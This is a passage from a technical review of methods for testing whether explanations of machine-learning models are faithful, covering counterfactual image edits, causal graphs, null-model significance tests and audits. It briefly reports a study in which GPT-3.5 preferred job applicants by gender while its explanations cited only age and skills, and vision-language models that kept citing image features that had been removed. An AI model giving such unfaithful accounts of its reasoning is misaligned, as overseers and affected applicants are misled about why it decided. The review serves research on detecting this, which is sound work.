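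*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor et al., 2023) gives an example of an image editor that reproduces a confound in the data. A chest drain is a common treatment for a collapsed lung, and only 1% of the images in one X-ray collection show a drain without a collapsed lung. Testing which of the two a classifier detects requires removing the collapsed lung from an image and keeping the drain, but an existing method that edits from a text instruction alone removed both. After such an edit, the classifier's answer could change from "collapsed lung" to "no collapsed lung" whichever feature it used. The test would then appear to support an explanation that named the collapsed lung, even if the classifier had detected only the drain.

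Their own method uses one mask to mark the area to edit and another to mark the area to keep. The editor works in small steps, and the method restores the area to keep after each step. This gave them 628 images with a drain and no collapsed lung, compared with 16 real ones in the test set. A classifier that was 93.3% accurate on the ordinary test images was right about only 17.9% of the edited ones, so it had been relying largely on the drain.

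Flaws in the edits could also have caused this drop, so Pérez-García and colleagues tested a second classifier that they had also trained to outline the collapsed lung and the drain. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, which suggests that flaws were not the main cause. The masks work only if someone knows which feature to protect and the two features occupy different parts of the image, as a ladder and doors do. They can't separate a bar's colour from its orientation.

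### Testing explanations with newer editors

Since 2025, researchers have used language models and image editors to automate much of this work. Many of these studies test a model's written explanations of its own answers. These explanations are not surrogates, but the same intervention can test both.

In *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of trials. Age and skills therefore can't have been the main reason for its choice.

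For larger tests, Matton and colleagues had a second language model edit one concept at a time. They measure an effect as the distance between the distributions of answers before and after each edit, averaged over the edits:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ is the concept's current value, $\mathcal{C}'$ is the set of alternative values, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question after the edit. $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so shifts in opposite directions can't cancel, whereas they did for the patches.

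*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the edit. The method edits an image feature that a vision-language model cites, confirms that most of the change falls in the right place, and repeats the question. In one example, a model identified a racket and cited its strings as the reason. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited the strings.

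Across 300 questions and six models, both the answer and the new explanation were consistent with the edited image in only 44% to 60% of tests. A pass is less informative than a failure, because a model can pass even when its first explanation was spurious. For example, a model might cite a car's headlights without having used them. If the editor removes the headlights and the model then cites the tyres, it passes. Ding and colleagues say that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency.

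The check on the edit would also miss some inherited correlations. It accepts an edit if less than 30% of the area outside the target has changed, so an edit that also removed a chest drain could still pass.

The analyst still has to decide which features to test. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave that job to a language model. It proposes features, generates and edits images to test them, and revises its conclusion when new images contradict it. In one run, the language model first concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings. Further images showed that the detector gave its highest scores to bears that a child was playing with, and classrooms often contain children.

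To measure how well this works, Li and colleagues built models with known dependences. When a model depended on two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, the agent found both in four of five cases. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. It was also less successful with unusual dependences, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. Li and colleagues think the agent's expectations limited what it tested, a bias that human analysts may share.

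More realistic editing is not always better for this purpose. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents an editor that lets users switch concepts on and off but preserves the correlations between features, so switching on "red" could also add a ladder.

### Learning a causal graph from recorded outputs

Sometimes the analyst cannot alter the input. Outsiders have thousands of recorded COMPAS scores, for instance, but can't run COMPAS on an altered record. They could estimate effects from the existing records, but *MCCE* (2024) shows, for linear models, that unrecorded concepts can bias the estimated effects of recorded ones.

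Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, propose a method that allows for unrecorded causes. It needs only the model's outputs and a list of readable features for each input, such as a bird's wing shape and wing colour. An existing algorithm called FCI then builds a causal graph:

1. Connect every pair of variables, counting the model's output as one of them.
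2. Test whether each pair is independent, first directly and then among cases that match on other variables. Remove the connection if any test finds no dependence.
3. Use the pattern of independences to work out the direction of the remaining connections where possible. The analyst adds one fact, that the output cannot cause the contents of the image.
4. Repeat the process on resampled data and count how often each connection appears.

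The connections between a feature $Z$ and the output $\hat{Y}$ have these meanings:

| Connection | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $Z \to \hat{Y}$ | The feature is a cause of the output |
| $Z \leftrightarrow \hat{Y}$ | The feature is not a cause, but the two share an unrecorded cause |
| $Z \circ\!\!\to \hat{Y}$ | The feature is a cause, or the two share an unrecorded cause, or both |
| None | The two are independent, at least among cases that match on some other features |

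Given enough data, the algorithm finds the right graph if no recorded feature completely determines another and if every independence in the data reflects a missing causal connection. The second assumption is called faithfulness, but it is unrelated to the faithfulness of an explanation.

The two-patch example violates this assumption. Each patch alone is independent of the output, so FCI removes both patches in the first round of tests. It therefore never compares images with the same pair of patches, which would have shown that colour makes no difference. The final graph marks colour as a possible cause and leaves the patches unconnected. The linear surrogate makes a similar mistake, but the graph leaves open the possibility that colour and the output share an unrecorded cause.

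Sani and colleagues tested the method on 20,000 artificial images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. A neural network detected the four shapes, and a logistic regression used its detections to predict a label. The regression's weights were 1.56 for a horizontal bar, 1.28 for a vertical bar, 0.09 for a circle and 0.07 for a triangle, so the output depended almost entirely on the bars. Triangles appeared more often in images with horizontal bars.

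The researchers then left horizontal bars out of the list of features, as an analyst might by mistake. An ordinary surrogate would probably have given weight to triangles as a substitute. Using FCI, the researchers instead found that triangles and the output shared an unrecorded cause. This correctly ruled out triangles as a cause of the output and indicated that an important feature was missing.

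In the graph, vertical bars were only a possible cause of the model's output. Even a definite arrow would not have proved that the model used them, because an arrow in such a graph can stand for an indirect effect. Vertical bars made horizontal bars more likely in these images. If the model had used horizontal bars alone, the pattern of independences would have been the same, and so would the graph. Adding a vertical bar to an image and changing nothing else would have distinguished the two cases.

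They also applied the method to two image classifiers. For a classifier that sorts birds into nine groups, the most stable of the possible causes were wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape, while wing colour and tail pattern were less stable. For a pneumonia classifier, the most stable were three findings that radiologists associate with the disease, including fluid around the lungs. LIME and SHAP only highlighted regions of the same images.

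Sani and colleagues call the pneumonia result reassuring because the findings are clinically relevant. Clinical relevance makes the result plausible, but they did not know which features the network used and did not edit the X-rays to find out. The analysis also used only 240 images. Since FCI removes a connection whenever a test fails to detect dependence, a small dataset can make it drop features that the model uses.

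### Features that a network represents but does not use

Changing a feature in the input shows whether the output depends on it, but not whether the network represents it internally. In Sani and colleagues' simulation, the network detected triangles with 97.8% accuracy, but triangles had almost no weight in the regression. Adding a triangle shifts the predicted probability by less than two percentage points. If the detections enter the regression as zeros and ones, adding a triangle can never change the predicted label, because the label is positive only when both bars are present.

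If a linear probe detected triangles in this network, it would correctly show that the network represents them, but explaining the predicted label by the presence of triangles would still be spurious. The network also has a separate output that indicates whether a triangle is present, and the same explanation would be true of that output.

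## Statistical tests for rejecting an explanation

Fitting a surrogate or editing a feature gives an analyst a number, but researchers have no agreed way to decide whether that number is good enough to keep the explanation. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that popular explanation methods are algorithms without a stated problem to solve, so nobody can say when their output is wrong. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues never defined which features LIME should highlight, so importance is defined only by the algorithm itself.

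In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences. By the model's count, 56% of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Even so, 26 had found explanations at least moderately helpful.

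Haufe and colleagues offer one testable criterion. An explanation method satisfies it if every feature the method marks as important is statistically associated with the outcome the model learned to predict. Suppose that $x_1 = y - x_2$, where $y$ is the outcome and $x_2$ is unrelated to it. A model that adds the two features recovers $y$ exactly. LIME and SHAP assign importance to $x_2$, so they fail the criterion. Yet the model does use $x_2$, since changing it alone changes the output.

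The opposite happens in the two-patch example, where a surrogate that uses colour satisfies the criterion because colour is associated with class, although the target model does not use colour. The criterion tests an explanation against the data, so it can't reject one that is true of the data but wrong about the model. Haufe and colleagues want explanations tested against the data because people use them to look for faults in data and to make scientific discoveries. They call the criterion necessary but not sufficient.

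### A t-test on the colour weight

The obvious statistical test for a surrogate is the t-test that regression packages report for each coefficient. With 1,000 two-patch images, the colour weight of 0.8 has a standard error of $0.6/\sqrt{1000} = 0.019$, so its t-value is about 42 and its p-value is below $10^{-200}$.

The test correctly rejects its null hypothesis, which is that the best linear surrogate gives colour a weight of zero on images like these. The error is in reading this result as evidence about what the target model uses.

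Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, are careful about this. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who introduced TCAV.) They select features by their average absolute SHAP value, fit a linear surrogate to the target model's outputs, and report standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values for the coefficients. They describe the coefficients as projections of the model's response, not causal effects. For the two-patch model, a table of this kind would look like this:

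| Feature | SHAP importance | Surrogate coefficient | t-value with 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patch | 0.5 | 0 | near 0 |
| Second patch | 0.5 | 0 | near 0 |
| Colour | 0 | 0.8 | 42 |

The SHAP column is right about this model, and the other two columns would mislead most readers. Showing them side by side at least exposes the conflict. The comparison works only with the version of SHAP that fills in missing features from a background dataset without regard to the features it keeps. A version that accounts for the correlations between features would attribute part of the prediction to colour. Kim and colleagues also check whether the coefficients are stable across resamples of the data, but the colour weight would pass that check too.

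### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. In the paper's example, a linear probe on the activations of a language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

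The remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones:

1. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the result, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Give a network of the same design random weights, apply the same method and record the result. Do this $B$ times.
4. Calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)}_{\text{null}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

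where the numerator counts the random networks that did at least as well as the trained one. Adding 1 to both parts of the fraction treats the trained network as one more draw. If the trained network really is no different from the random ones, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is then at most 5%, whatever the value of $B$. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is $1/21$, or about 0.048, for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100.

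Twenty random networks are enough for a single test at the 5% level, but too few for a test that corrects for multiple comparisons. Without such a correction, an fMRI study found apparent brain activity in a dead salmon. An analyst who tests 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12 needs a p-value of about 0.0042 or less for at least one layer, which requires at least 239 random networks.

The sentiment task used 1,000 sentences, the language model BERT and 100 random versions of it. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but no layer was reliably better than the random versions. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were reliably better than the random versions. A random network still receives the words, and its layers preserve enough information about them for a probe to read, so doing better than guessing shows very little about what training added.

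The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the word embeddings of a small model, Pythia-160M, and randomised the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last of the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better in the final layers. The test therefore supports a real effect of the trained layers, but a much smaller one than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

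### A null model that ignores colour

A network with random weights lacks everything training provides, so outperforming it does not show which part of the training matters. Suppose we add 98 patches to each two-patch image, making each new patch black or white at random, independently of class. The target model still compares the original two patches and ignores everything else. A linear surrogate with all 101 inputs again gives colour a weight of 0.8.

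Let the test statistic be the colour weight after rescaling each network's outputs to a variance of 1. For simplicity, we treat a random network as a weighted sum of its inputs with independent, normally distributed weights. Colour is one of 101 inputs, so its rescaled weight is typically about $1/\sqrt{101}$, or 0.1. None of 100 random networks will come near 0.8, so the p-value is 0.0099 and the surrogate passes the test even though the explanation is spurious.

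The result also depends on factors unrelated to the target model's use of colour, such as the number of inputs. Without the 98 extra patches, a random network would have only three inputs to spread its weights over, so it would have a one in ten chance of a colour weight of 0.8 or more. The p-value would then be about 0.1, and the surrogate would fail the test.

A better null model has everything the target model has except the claimed mechanism. The analyst could make 100 copies of the training images, repaint the frames by coin toss in each copy, and train a network on each. These networks learn to compare the patches and ignore colour. They give the same outputs as the target model on the original images, so the surrogate fitted to each one also has a colour weight of 0.8. All 100 null statistics are at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is $101/101 = 1$.

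A test against this null can also detect a model that does use colour. On the original images, a network that ignores colour can't have a colour weight above 0.8, apart from sampling error, because its weight is highest when it predicts every class correctly. A target model that responds only to colour has a weight of 1. It classifies 90% of the images correctly, so its null networks would ignore colour and have the same accuracy. They would all have lower colour weights, and the p-value would be 0.0099.

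An analyst who can repaint images and query the target model does not need these networks, because editing the images directly is simpler. The null is more useful to someone who only has recorded outputs. For example, a critic of ProPublica's race coefficient could build scores that do not use race, fit the same regression to them and see how large the race coefficient is.

*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) used nulls of this stronger kind. It studied networks trained to solve physical equations, such as those for heat or shock waves, and tested whether their activations represented quantities like the steepness of the solution. For each of the first six equations, it compared the trained networks with five untrained networks and 15 trained on other equations. A quantity passed only if its score in the trained networks exceeded the 95th percentile of its scores in the other 20.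 Of 25 quantities, 16 passed with linear probes and 13 with single features from a sparse autoencoder. All 25 would have passed a more common null, which shuffles each quantity's values across the points of the solution, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that any network produces.

Even with networks trained on other equations, one confound remained, because the solution itself might predict the quantity. Patil and colleagues checked this for three further equations by predicting each term of the equation from the network's output and the position in space and time. For the flow terms, this prediction reached an R² of 0.81 to 0.96, so a probe could have succeeded largely by using the output. For the diffusion terms, it reached only 0.36 to 0.70, while the probes reached 0.99.

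### Redrawing a feature given the others

One can keep the target model and build null inputs instead of null networks. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) begins with an oncologist who receives a treatment recommendation and a list of the genes behind it. Gene activity is highly correlated, so a careless explanation method could lead the oncologist to believe that the model had identified cancer-driving genes that it does not use.

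Their test asks whether the model's output for an input $x$ is surprising compared with its outputs when one feature takes other values. The analyst needs a distribution $Q$ that supplies uninformative but realistic values for the feature, given all the others. For each feature, the analyst draws $K$ new values from $Q$, runs the model on each altered input $\tilde{x}^{(k)}$, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T(f(\tilde{x}^{(k)})) \ge T(f(x))\}}{K+1}$$

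Here $T$ turns the output into a test statistic, such as the score for one class. A standard correction then sets the threshold for all the p-values together to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported features that are false. Burns and colleagues usually set the limit at 20%.

The null hypothesis in this test allows a feature to have small effects, as long as they are no larger than those of uninformative values. The textbook approach to correlated data is to test whether the feature and the output are independent given the other features. However, a neural network's output almost always changes slightly when any input changes, so with enough precision every feature would fail a test of independence.

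Thousands of draws from a large image generator would be slow, so Burns and colleagues also devised a version with one draw per feature. The analyst records the difference $z = T(f(x)) - T(f(\tilde{x}))$ for every feature tested and looks for the smallest cut-off $z^*$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{z \le -z^*\}}{\#\{z \ge z^*\}} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit on false discoveries. Features with $z \ge z^*$ count as discoveries. Uninformative features should produce large negative differences as often as large positive ones, so the numerator estimates how many of the discoveries are false.

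Neither version of the test would accept the spurious explanation of the two-patch model, because that model ignores the colour of the frame and redrawing the colour never changes its output. Every redrawn statistic therefore equals the original, so the first version gives a p-value of 1 and every $z$ in the second is 0.

The tests can fail to detect that a model uses colour. Suppose the target model responds only to colour, and the analyst redraws colour from its natural distribution given the patches. For an image with a red frame and patches that differ, 90% of the new frames are red again. With 100 draws, the p-value is about 0.9.

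The one-draw version does better because it combines many images. Let $q$ be the share of images whose colour matches their class, and let $T$ be the score for the class that the model originally chose. A redrawn frame differs from the original with probability $2q(1-q)$, and the output changes only when the frame does. No difference is negative, so with $\alpha = 0.2$ the test needs at least five changes to give a significant result.

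| Colour matches class | Expected changes in 1,000 images | Chance that the test reports colour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | nearly 100% |
| 90% | 180 | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 20 | nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 2 | 5% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

As the correlation approaches 1, the test loses all its power, because the redrawn frames are realistic and so nearly always keep their original colour. An analyst could restore the power by choosing each colour with a coin toss, but that would produce some frames unlike the data, which Burns and colleagues advise against.

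Their simulations show a similar loss. One target model responded only to whether pairs of features passed a threshold. The one-draw test found about 83% of the important features when the features were independent. When they were correlated, it found at most 2.5%, and the test with repeated draws found none. This is probably because the redrawn values often passed the threshold too, which left the output unchanged. For a neural network that added up its features, the one-draw test found about 61% of the important ones despite the correlation.

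The tests controlled false discoveries well in these simulations, with a highest observed rate of 21.2% against the limit of 20%. The mathematical guarantee is weaker. It holds for the one-draw test if the differences are independent. For several patches in each of many images, the proven limit is $\alpha$ times the largest number of patches in an image. With at most five patches per image and $\alpha = 0.2$, that limit is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

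Results on photographs depended on the generator that filled in the missing patches. In one photograph, replacing the airship lowered the predicted probability of the airship class from 0.97 to 0.05. Replacing a piece of empty sky lowered it to 0.81, and the test also marked the sky as important. The generated sky looked unrealistic, so the model was probably reacting to a flaw in the picture. Moving the tested boxes by one pixel also changed some selections.

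In another photograph, of two impala, LIME highlighted only the animal on the left. Replacing that animal hardly changed the probability of "impala", whereas replacing the one on the right reduced it sharply. Burns and colleagues conclude that LIME had identified a feature the model did not use. They may be right, but the model might use the left impala only when the right one is hidden. LIME hides random combinations of patches, so it would pick up such an effect, and a test that replaces one animal at a time would miss it.

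### Accepted explanations that fail a second test

Rejecting every available null does not prove that an explanation is right. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows that an acceptance test can fail badly without nulls. Physicists often accept a simplified description of a system if it predicts its own future. A description that represents every state as zero does this perfectly but contains no information. It passed such a test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems.

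The study then examined features that sparse autoencoders found in Pythia language models. Its descriptive test labels a feature with the token most over-represented after the positions where the feature is active. The test accepts the label if the token follows those positions more than four times as often as usual. The researchers tried the test on 16 null features, including random directions and scrambled copies of real features, and it rejected the label for all of them.

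They next took 600 strongly enriched features and asked whether the labels described what the features did. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the model's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the labelled token, $\Delta L_C$, and everything else, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$. A label had support if $\Delta L_C$ was positive and

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error of the difference}} > 1.96$$

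For comparison, they removed control features that were about as active but had different labels, and measured the effect on the same token. After they dropped features with too little data or no suitable control, 405 remained. Removal supported 45% of the enriched features and 0.5% of the controls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 29 to 58 percentage points.

The descriptive test was informative, but more than half the labels it accepted failed the second test. Some of those labels may be spurious, naming a token that only tends to follow the text the feature responds to. For others, the second test may have missed a real effect. The researchers checked its sensitivity using directions they expected to influence the labelled token. In the larger model, removing these directions often had the wrong effect, so the check could not validate the test there. In the smaller model,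 the test detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the enriched features.

If the test were equally sensitive to real features, about 44% of the labels in the smaller model would be right. The true figure may be higher, because a direction chosen for its influence is easier to detect than an ordinary feature. The researchers also switched features on in places where they were normally inactive. Across both models, this supported 65% of the labels, and at least one of the two experiments supported 70%.

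### Auditing explanations from outside

All these tests require access to the model or the means to build others like it. A loan applicant has only a decision and an explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked whether many such people could pool what they know to check whether a company's explanations match its decisions.

They treat a local explanation of $f$ at $x$ as a region $R_x$ around $x$ and a simple classifier $g_x$ that is supposed to imitate $f$ there. The local loss is the rate at which the two disagree on real cases in the region:

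$$L(x) = \Pr\bigl[g_x(x') \ne f(x') \,\big|\, x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

The auditor chooses a tolerance $\gamma$ and tries to estimate the share of people whose explanations have a local loss of at least $\gamma$. To check one person's explanation, the auditor needs other people whose cases fall in the same region. The difficulty of the audit therefore depends on the locality $\lambda$, the probability that a random case falls in the smallest region.

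Let $\epsilon$ be the larger of the two errors that the auditor will accept, one in the tolerance and one in the estimated share. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing procedure there are a classifier and a set of explanations that defeat it. If the number of cases is at most

$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1 \epsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants, the auditor's estimate is wrong with probability at least one third. Pooling weak evidence from many sparsely filled regions does not get round this, because they construct classifiers for which a few cases per region reveal nothing. For small errors, the number of cases has to grow roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. They also give a procedure that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to $1/\lambda$, so the bound is close to the best possible.

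Locality can be tiny when there are many features. In one example, the inputs lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the classifier gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. A linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either disagrees with the classifier on at least a sixth of its region, or covers a region with a probability of at most $3^{1-d}$. This bound is about one case in 20,000 with 10 features and one in 1.2 billion with 20, so with 20 features even a large group of customers would probably never find another case in the region.

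These are worst-case results for an auditor who sees only existing cases. A particular company's explanations might be easier to check. The framework does not cover SHAP, whose explanations have no obvious region where they apply. An auditor who can submit invented cases can fill an explanation's region with them, which is why Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think meaningful audits require more access to the model.

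Even passing the audit would not rule out a spurious explanation. The rule "red means fire engine" applies to every photograph in the collection, so $\lambda$ is 1 and an auditor needs few examples. The local loss is 2%, so the rule passes at any tolerance above that. The audit measures fidelity on real cases, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that passing is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

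### When the evidence fits several explanations

The tests above can fail for lack of data, but sometimes no amount of the same kind of data would help. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as a lack of identifiability. An analyst defines a task by choosing the questions that an explanation should answer, the set $\mathcal{E}$ of permitted explanations, and a measure $D$ of error. If $\mu$ says how often each question $q$ arises, the average error of an explanation $e$ is

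$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\bigl[D(\text{system's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\bigr]$$

and the task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the smallest average error, not counting differences that the analyst considers unimportant.

The paper's minimal example has one input $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal components, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$. The output $Y$ is 1 if either component is 1. An explanation is a list of the components that matter, and its predictions come from running the system with every other component fixed at 0. The table shows what each explanation predicts for $Y$, with wrong predictions in bold.

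| Question | Actual $Y$ | Only $A$ matters | Only $B$ matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set $A$ to 0 | $X$ | **0** | $X$ | $X$ |
| Set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | **$X$** | 1 |
| Set $B$ to 0 | $X$ | $X$ | **0** | $X$ |
| Set $B$ to 1 | 1 | **$X$** | 1 | 1 |

Without interventions, all three explanations fit the data perfectly, and more observations would not break the tie. Preferring the shortest explanation rules out "both" but leaves no way to choose between $A$ and $B$, because swapping the two components leaves the system unchanged. Switching $A$ off does not change the output, so an analyst may wrongly conclude that only $B$ matters. Switching $A$ on when $X$ is 0 reveals the mistake. Only "both matter" fits the results of all four interventions.

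The classifier that labels any vehicle that is red or has a ladder a "fire engine" has the same structure, and repainting an ambulance red corresponds to switching $A$ on. The paper calls this overdetermination, because each of two mechanisms is sufficient on its own. In underspecification, by contrast, the evidence fits several explanations even though the system may have only one mechanism. A model that uses only the ladder is an example of underspecification if every red vehicle in the data has a ladder. More varied interventions help with overdetermination, and restricting the permitted explanations helps with underspecification.

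Restricting the explanations can produce a unique answer that is still wrong. In the two-patch example, suppose the questions are the target model's outputs on the original images, the permitted explanations are all weighted sums of the patches and colour, and the error is the squared difference. The only best answer is $0.8c$, so the task is identifiable, but the answer is spurious. The only warning is the remaining error of 0.36, which shows that no permitted explanation fits well. The paper recommends reporting this error along with the result, and reporting every explanation that fits equally well when there are several.

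### Objections to the statistical view

The paper argues that many existing fixes for faulty methods, such as random baselines and limits on the capacity of probes, are themselves statistical remedies introduced one case at a time. This is its reply to researchers who would rather fix each method separately than adopt a general statistical framework. The framework is also compatible with the objection that a network implements one particular algorithm and that researchers should look for it, because they would need evidence that singles out that algorithm.

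Others would choose the simplest of several equally good explanations. The paper accepts simplicity as a reason to restrict the permitted explanations, but points out that it can't distinguish between $A$ and $B$. Simplicity can also favour the wrong answer, as it does with colour in the two-patch example.

The paper also considers the view that explanations are descriptive statistics of a function and make no causal claims. It finds no conflict with this view as long as the questions concern only observed behaviour, which would include Rudin's "summaries of predictions". But researchers often claim that a component carries out a particular step, and only an intervention can test that claim.

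The last alternative is to judge explanations by how useful they are. The researchers share this practical attitude, but argue that a benchmark of usefulness also needs a null model and a measure of uncertainty, because otherwise an explanation could score well even if it would do just as well for a random network. Usefulness also depends on the purpose. The colour rule helps forecast the two-patch model's outputs on more images like the original ones, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to repaint a frame.

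The researchers do not apply their framework to exploratory work or to studies of what people understand. They also admit that an analyst can still choose the questions and the permitted explanations so that a favourite explanation wins; the framework requires only that the analyst disclose the choice.
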